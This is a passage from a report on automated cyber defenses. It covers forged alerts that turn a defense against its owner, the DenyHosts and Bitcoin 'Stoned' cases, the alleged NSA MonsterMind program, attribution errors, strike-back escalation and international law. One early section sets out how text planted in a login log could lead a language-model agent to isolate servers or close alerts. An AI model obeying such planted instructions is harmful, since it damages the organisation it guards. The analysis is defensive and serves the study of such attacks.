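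### Trained defenders and language models

Defenders trained by reinforcement learning also act on alerts that an attacker can provoke. On Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range, false alerts from ordinary office work made the best trained defender more disruptive than the focused attack it was fighting, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. An intruder who deliberately triggered similar alerts could therefore do more damage through the defender than by breaking in.

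Like DenyHosts, a language-model agent that checks a login log reads text supplied by visitors. An attacker might plant a sentence saying that the payroll server is infected and the agent must isolate it, or that the latest alerts come from an authorized test and the agent should close them. DenyHosts needed only a stricter pattern to reject Cid's forgery, because a server writes each kind of log entry in a fixed format. But a language model receives its owner's instructions and the log as one stream of text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it won't follow instructions planted in the log.

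Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or filter the text before the model reads it. Neither helps if the attacker plants false information instead of an instruction. Suppose an attacker forges a log entry to make it look as though the payroll server is encrypting files. An agent that treats the entry as true will isolate the server while following its owner's instructions exactly. A human analyst might believe the entry too, but could phone the payroll department before acting.

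High scores in ordinary tests are no evidence that an agent can resist such tricks. The attacker in Frydman and colleagues' trials, for example, never tried to mislead the agents. If an agent has full administrative access, as Balassone and colleagues' defenders did, anyone who manages to plant an instruction for it could make it do whatever an administrator can.

It is safer to separate reading the logs from acting on them. One model could read the logs and fill in a short form with the suspect machine and the type of attack, while ordinary software checks whether the rules allow a response. The form would have no field for a planted instruction to erase a disk, but an attacker could still trick the model into entering the wrong machine's name.

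### Real attacks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers working on their own machines. The clearest real case of planted signatures is from 2014, when Microsoft's free antivirus program began reporting the 1987 Stoned virus in the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of all Bitcoin payments. Many users keep a full copy of the blockchain. The Register's *Bitcoin blockchain allegedly infected by ancient 'Stoned' virus* (2014) describes the match as probably accidental.

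Someone almost certainly put pieces of the Stoned virus in the Bitcoin blockchain deliberately. Stevens (2014), in *Stoned Bitcoin*, found them in payments from early April. On April 2, someone had posted a method for doing this online, along with addresses that imitated the signatures of more than 400 malicious programs. Stevens searched the whole blockchain and found such addresses in eight payments, the first about 28 hours after the post. Whoever made the payments may have only wanted to see whether the method worked. Microsoft stopped its program from flagging the blockchain but kept its ability to detect the real virus, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *DOS/STONED incident*.

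A redirect may have turned Lycos's screensavers against Lycos in 2004, which would make it an earlier case. Mayhem's decoy crashes in DARPA's 2016 final worked on the same principle, but that was a contest.

Two cases in ten years are too few to estimate a rate, and the true number could be much higher. A planted signature that deletes a log also deletes the record of how the signature arrived. Accidental false positives are so common that a victim may also blame the vendor, as The Register did in its first guess. But an attacker who is already inside a network usually has simpler ways to do damage, and ransomware makes more money than deleting a mailbox.

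### What each safeguard leaves open

Requiring independent evidence before acting helps only if the attacker can't supply all of it. Two detectors that read the same forged log are no better than one. The Autograph paper suggested checking new signatures across many sites, but Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker could send the same packets to every site.

Newsome and colleagues preferred evidence that is harder to fake. Some systems collect it by monitoring a vulnerable program while an attack takes control and recording which bytes were responsible. This slows a server considerably, so it suits a few monitoring machines better than a whole network. Attackers also still have some room to manipulate the results. Chung and Mok explained how an attacker could attach an ordinary web request to a genuine attack, so that one such system would correctly detect the attack and then block the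 ordinary request.

Limiting the number of actions that defensive software may take keeps an attacker from using it to shut down a whole company at once. If the software may isolate 20 computers an hour, forged alerts can isolate no more than 20 in that hour. But an attacker could use up the limit on unimportant laptops and then release ransomware, which the software could no longer contain. Even without that tactic, a limit of 20 would have been too low for the Darktrace customer of 2019, where at least 40 devices showed signs of encryption. A limit also doesn't protect against a single well-aimed action, such as deleting a customer database.

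One protection against that is a list of machines or files the defense must never touch, but an intruder on an exempt server can then work undisturbed. Exempting files is harder than exempting machines. Vendors can recognize a Windows system file by its exact contents or digital signature, but logs and databases change constantly, so a list has to identify them by location or format. Malware can imitate a format, as Bar and Cohen showed, and can hide in an exempt folder if the attacker can write there. The software must also apply the list to every action, which DenyHosts failed to do when Cid's forged entry bypassed its list.

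Expiry can't restore deleted files, but it limits how long a mistaken block lasts, provided the attacker doesn't repeat the trick. If a ban lasts ten minutes and takes five forged log entries to trigger, an attacker can keep a customer out all day with 720 entries, which a simple program can send. Shortening the ban would reduce the harm from each forgery but let real password guessers return sooner.

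Programs that store text from strangers can reduce the danger themselves. Wressnegger and colleagues noted that Apple Mail keeps each message in its own file, so the user loses one e-mail to a planted signature instead of the whole mailbox. Separate files would be impractical for a log with thousands of entries an hour. Encrypting stored text with a local key hides any signature from the antivirus program, but it also hides real malware and makes the log harder for staff to read.

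An organization can also bar its antivirus software from deleting the organization's most important files and let it only quarantine them. If the software quarantines a database by mistake, staff can restore it once they notice, but everything that depends on the database stops until they do. Yair's attack could also delete the quarantine folder, so the organization still needs a backup on a machine that the antivirus software cannot reach.

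## Preventing escalation between states, 2014 to 2026

An attacker who tricks a defense into isolating the wrong server harms one organization. If the defense also strikes back at computers abroad, the same trick can damage systems in another country, whose government may mistake this for a deliberate attack.

### MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, who had leaked files from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine about a secret NSA program called MonsterMind, which he said was still in development. The program would look for traffic patterns typical of foreign cyberattacks and counterattack with no person involved, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

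Snowden's main objection was that attackers route their traffic through other countries. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Pentagon's reply to FloodNet in 1998 avoided this problem because the protesters' browsers contacted the Pentagon directly. Snowden also objected that the NSA would have to intercept virtually all private communications entering the United States.

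The claim that the NSA was building MonsterMind, an automatic strike-back system, rests on Snowden's word. The NSA declined to discuss the specifics, and nobody appears to have published a document that describes the system. SecurityWeek attributed the story to a leaked document, but the Monitor's article mentions only interviews.

The evidence is better for Tutelage, an automated defense of the Pentagon's own networks. NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015), a set of slides from 2011, describes its existing and planned abilities, which included redirecting attacks as well as raising alerts. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes the researcher Ben Buchanan's description of what appears to be the same system, which could block or slow traffic, send the attacker unexpected replies, or make a failed attack look successful. By 2011 the NSA was using it against 28 major categories of threats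 and credited its defenders with stopping an intrusion aimed at four senior military leaders.

Buchanan also found that the NSA had placed code on computers around the world. When intelligence about a target arrived, this code could reset the target's connections, redirect its traffic or send it malicious software. The NSA thus had most of the parts for a system like MonsterMind, but the published files do not show that it had connected them so that software could choose foreign targets without approval.

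Snowden also said that in 2012 the NSA tried to hack a major Syrian router and accidentally disabled it, temporarily crippling internet access in the country. If so, a strike-back could do unintended damage abroad even when it reaches the intended machine.

### Two attribution errors

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US military systems, in an incident investigators named Solar Sunrise. About 2,000 Marines were on their way to the Persian Gulf, and war with Iraq seemed close. Investigators traced some of the traffic through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. The deputy defense secretary called the intrusions the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen (National Security Archive, 2023).

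After three weeks, investigators identified the intruders as two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them. The Californians confessed in front of their parents, according to an FBI record.

Three clues had pointed to Iraq: the timing, the route and the choice of military targets. If a program had started with odds of 1 to 100 that Iraq was responsible and multiplied them by ten for each clue, it would have reached odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. But hackers also broke into military computers in quiet months, so the timing and the targets were much weaker evidence than that. If the program had then struck at Emirnet, it would have disrupted a neutral country's internet provider and one of Iraq's few links to the outside world, shortly before a possible war.

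The alarm in Vermont began after the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published technical details of Russian hacking, including a list of suspicious addresses, on December 29, 2016. Organizations across the country searched their networks for matches, and the next day the Burlington Electric Department, a city utility, reported one to federal authorities. According to the South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop may not be result of Russian hack*, an employee's computer had connected to a flagged address while he was checking his Yahoo e-mail.

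Someone in the government tipped off The Washington Post, which reported that evening that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop was not connected to the grid's controls. Officials later told the utility that traffic with the same address had turned up elsewhere in the country and might be harmless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*. By then politicians had reacted with alarm (Morris (2016)). The utility's spokesman blamed officials who had "improperly shared inaccurate information" (Hackett (2017)), although the utility itself had said in its first statement that it had detected the malware.

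The address justified inspecting one laptop. Each retelling added a conclusion that the address could not support: that the laptop was infected, that Russia was responsible, and that the target was the grid. People made all of these errors, so human involvement doesn't prevent misattribution. But it did leave time to correct mistakes before anyone struck back. The corrections came within days in Vermont and within three weeks in Solar Sunrise.

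### How two defenses could escalate

The worst fear about automatic strike-back is a spiral between two systems that both react in seconds. It could develop like this:

1. A criminal attacks country A through a hijacked server in country B.
2. A's defense disables that server and several others that it links to the attack.
3. One of the servers also runs a hospital's records. B's defense detects an attack from A and disables the computers it came from.
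4. A's defense treats this as proof that B was behind the original attack, and responds more strongly.
5. B's defense now has the same reason to respond more strongly to A.

Neither government has decided to attack, and the logs on each side show only responses to the other's aggression.

Whether the exchange dies out depends on how large each reply is compared with the last. Suppose A's first action disables 100 computers, each later action is g times as large as the one before, and the actions are 30 seconds apart. The nth action then disables 100 × g^(n − 1) computers:

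| Action | Time since the first | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5th | 2 minutes | 6 | 100 | 506 |
| 10th | 4.5 minutes | Less than 1 | 100 | 3,844 |
| 20th | 9.5 minutes | Less than 1 | 100 | 221,684 |

If g is below 1, the total approaches 100/(1 − g) computers, which is 200 for g = 0.5 and 1,000 for g = 0.9. If g is above 1, the damage grows until the software runs out of targets or somebody stops it.

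Replying in kind can still lead to escalation. If both sides try to do exactly as much damage as they have suffered, but overestimate their own losses by 20%, then g is 1.2 and the 20th action disables about 3,200 computers. One cautious country can end the exchange. If A's replies are half as large as B's actions and B's replies are 1.5 times as large as A's, each full round multiplies the damage by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. This supports one of two remedies proposed by Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment research institute. He suggests that states hold back from potentially escalatory cyber operations even without an agreement.

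The other country also has to notice an action and regard it as an attack. If that happens 40% of the time, and each reply is 1.5 times as large as the action, g averages only 0.6.

### Flash crashes and the record of restraint

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares the danger to a stock-market "flash crash". On May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped wipe about $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes. Prices soon recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that the recovery began after an exchange's software halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

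Regulators then introduced similar "circuit breakers" for individual stocks. An exchange can stop every trader at once, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent, and he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. In 2010 the exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo the effects of a hospital spending hours without its records.

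The comparison with trading programs overstates how often national defenses would interact. Trading programs operate in the same market all day and are built to react to one another. Two national defenses would come into contact only if both could act abroad and one of them hit something the other was protecting. There is no known case of two such defenses escalating against each other.

States have also attacked one another's computers for decades without going to war over it. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet worm to destroy about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iranian hackers later flooded the websites of American banks, and the exchange went no further. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Israel did bomb a building used by Hamas hackers in May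 2019, but the two sides were already exchanging rocket fire and air strikes.

Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that states have shown this restraint because serious cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, have uncertain and often limited effects, and let governments respond to a provocation without killing anyone. In the model's terms, g has usually been well below 1.

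That is strong evidence about governments but weaker evidence about software, because officials in those cases had days or months to decide whether and how to reply. A shortage of skilled people has also limited operations. Just Security expects autonomous agents to remove that limit and run campaigns at a speed and scale that people cannot match.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre argued that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same error in the same way, whereas every copy of a program may. For example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers. A similar fault in a strike-back system could affect many countries at once.

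### Limits on acting abroad

The simplest safeguard is to let software act without approval only inside its owner's network. Dorothy Denning's *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense* (2014) separates defenses by whether their effects stay inside the defended network or reach beyond it. Another country can't respond to an action it never notices, and the defender keeps most of the benefit of speed. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a power grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. Britain's planned Cyber Shield is also meant for British networks.

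Under this rule, the attacker's server stays up and can be used to attack the same target again, or someone else. A large enough flood of traffic can also fill the defender's internet connection before it reaches any local filter. The boundary is less clear than it sounds, because a cloud company's own network includes machines in dozens of countries. Even an action on one's own property can do harm elsewhere. Blue Security, for example, pointed its web address at a blog host, which redirected an attack onto 10 million blogs.

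States could require a person to approve each action that has effects abroad. Scharre's best-known example of why such approval matters is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new and doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction. To do the same, a program would have needed to account for both considerations and have permission to act on them.

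Human approval is a much weaker safeguard if the person approving knows only what the software displays. In a 2018 scenario from the US National Defense University's NDU Press, an AI adviser warns American leaders of a possible Chinese strike, and at 5:15 they approve a show of force. China's AI adviser interprets this as preparation for an attack, and at 5:20 Chinese leaders approve a preemptive strike. The CNAS report describes a similar problem in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators faced some 2,000 alarms. They took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

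*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calls for political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk deployments of autonomous cyber systems. This would make elected officials responsible instead of technicians or vendors. But they would be approving the deployment in advance, so software might still choose the individual targets.

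A third safeguard is to forbid action abroad unless attribution reaches a set level of confidence. Suppose that hitting the wrong country does 20 times as much harm as hitting the right attacker prevents. Under the threshold C/(C + S), the required confidence would be at least 20/21, or about 95%. A country that acted 1,000 times a year at exactly that level would hit the wrong target about 50 times. C should also include the damage from the replies that a mistake provokes. If g is 0.9, these replies bring the total to ten times the initial damage, and the threshold rises to 99.5%.

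Confidence is hard to measure because a program's 95% is only as reliable as its evidence, and an attacker can forge much of that evidence. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect attribution to become more vulnerable to false signals generated by machines. *Stateless Attribution* (RAND, 2017) proposed that an international consortium, independent of governments, investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. Its findings would be more credible than those of the victim's own intelligence service, but they would arrive weeks or months later. Requiring them before any response would therefore rule out automatic strike-back, which seems acceptable after Solar Sunrise and Vermont.

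### Ways to slow down and explain

Rate limits slow an exchange without making the replies smaller. If the two sides took turns acting abroad, with at most one action per day in total, the tenth action in the example would come nine days after the first instead of four and a half minutes. Diplomats could intervene long before then. An automatic pause would stop the exchange at a set level of damage. With g = 1.5, a pause at 1,000 disabled computers would take effect after the fifth action. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes safeguards for military AI modeled on the circuit breakers that stock markets adopted after 2010.

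No one can impose a pause on two hostile states the way an exchange operator can halt trading, so each state would have to build its own pause and trust the other to do the same. An enemy who knew the threshold for the pause could also trigger it on purpose and then attack. A state can avoid most of that danger by pausing only its actions abroad and letting its software continue to block traffic and isolate machines at home.

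Hotlines let officials explain an accident before the other side responds. They are a type of confidence-building measure, which *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) considers as a way to reduce the risks of military AI. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 on a direct line for cyber crises, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the U.S. election. In 2024 the United Nations opened a worldwide directory of officials to contact about serious incidents.

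A hotline between states helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the call is answered, the other state may not believe that the software made a mistake, because a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. States could make this explanation more believable by telling others beforehand what their software may do without approval, but this would also help attackers evade the software or trigger it deliberately.

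Shared logs could support such an explanation. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for giving AI agents cryptographic identities and keeping action logs that outsiders can audit. If A's software signed and recorded every action, A could show B the alarm that triggered it. The records would be most useful between allies. A hostile state could keep a second set of agents that signed nothing, and few intelligence agencies would hand over logs that revealed how they detect intrusions. A signature also proves only which key someone used, and an intruder may have stolen that key.

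UN norms set expectations without any technical arrangement. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly then called on all states to follow. Under two of them, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context and the difficulty of attribution, and should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure. Csernatoni and Pawlak want clearer red lines against autonomous operations that target civilian infrastructure, hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons.

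Yazdinejad and colleagues object that norms and confidence-building measures presume that a person intended the action. Because the existing norm includes the word "intentionally", a state whose software disabled a hospital by mistake could say that it had kept the norm. A better rule would prohibit deploying software that can hit such targets without human approval, because a government chooses what its software can do. Other states would still have trouble checking compliance.

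States would also feel less pressure to strike back automatically if attacks did less damage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends analog resilience alongside political measures and defensive AI. If a water utility can run its pumps by hand for a week after an attack on its computers, the government has time to find out who was responsible.

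### What international law asks

The most detailed guide to the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. It isn't a treaty, and governments disagree with parts of it. It covers two justifications for actions abroad that fall short of war but would otherwise be illegal.

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that answers another state's illegal act. Under the manual and the general law of state responsibility, it has to meet several conditions:

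- The target state must be responsible for a breach of international law. A criminal who happens to be in that country is not enough, unless the state directs him or fails in a duty to stop him.
- The aim must be to make that state comply with its obligations. Punishment is not allowed, so a countermeasure must end when the violation does.
- The harm must be in proportion to the injury.
- The injured state should first demand that the other stop, and give notice of what it plans to do, although it may skip the notice in urgent cases.
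- The effects should be reversible as far as possible.
- The action must not violate the rights of a third state.

The exception for urgent cases allows some faster responses, but software would struggle to meet the other requirements. It would have to distinguish a state's operation from a criminal's, detect when the attack had stopped, and identify what else was running on the target machine. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken the law, however convincing the evidence looked.

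A state may plead necessity without blaming anyone. Its action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. The plea seems to suit an attack through a hijacked server, because the defender could disable the server without knowing who controls it.

In practice, the "no other way" condition excludes most automatic strike-back, because a defender that can stop the attack by blocking an address or isolating one of its own computers has another way. Striking back over Solar Sunrise would not have met the condition, since the intruders used a known flaw that the Pentagon could patch. Nor would it have qualified as a countermeasure, because neither Iraq nor the Emirates had taken part in the intrusion. The plea of necessity fits best when local defenses have already failed and lives are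 at risk, but software is poorly suited to judging whether either condition holds.

Governments also disagree about when they need a justification. The Tallinn Manual treats sovereignty as a rule that some cyber operations on foreign computers violate. Britain has said since 2018 that no specific rule of sovereignty prohibits such operations if they fall short of unlawful intervention. Under the British view, a state might legally be able to briefly disable a criminal's server abroad without pleading necessity.

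*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga for the same NATO center, examines how existing law applies when software chooses its own actions. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy. They expect proof to be the harder problem, for example when software has picked a target or expanded an operation beyond what its owners planned.

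### What states are doing

Japan has one of the clearest procedures for acting abroad. In May 2025, its parliament passed a law on active cyber defense that lets the police, and in some cases the military, enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers in other countries. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, and officers must consult the foreign minister before acting on a foreign server. Japanese officials have pointed to necessity as a possible legal basis for operations abroad.

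The procedure requires people to decide on each operation, so it does not authorize anything like MonsterMind. But in an emergency, officials may act first and inform the commission afterwards. Fast attacks will produce the most emergencies, so this exception may matter more than the usual procedure. The government planned to bring the law fully into force by 2027.

The United States has moved toward more automation and more action abroad. Kraprayoon and Ee report in *When AI runs the operations* that President Trump's cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Disruption can mean disabling an attacker's computers, and the pledge does not specify whether a person must approve each case. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the strategy treats offensive cyber operations as a more routine tool of government. They also see a growing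 role for private companies in these operations, which would make it harder to tell a state's action from a contractor's.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts cyber capabilities. Those capabilities are still subject to other military rules and the chain of command, though many of those rules are secret.

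The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap, since it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak think the most consequential autonomous cyber tools may appear in that area. For the systems that European rules do cover, they recommend monitoring after deployment, firm limits on what agents may do, and a way to suspend agents whose behavior changes. They also say Europe needs its own AI-enabled defenses because people alone will respond too slowly. They call the question of how to govern defensive AI agents that face hostile ones "largely unexplored".

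In July 2025 a temporary United Nations working group on cybersecurity, open to all member states, agreed to hand over its work to a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which was due to begin in 2026. Governments can use the forum to develop the 2015 norms and the contact directory. Yazdinejad and colleagues observe that the working group had discussed the responsibility of states but not the behavior of autonomous defenses. The new forum decides by consensus, so any government that wants to keep automatic strike-back as an option can block a rule against it.
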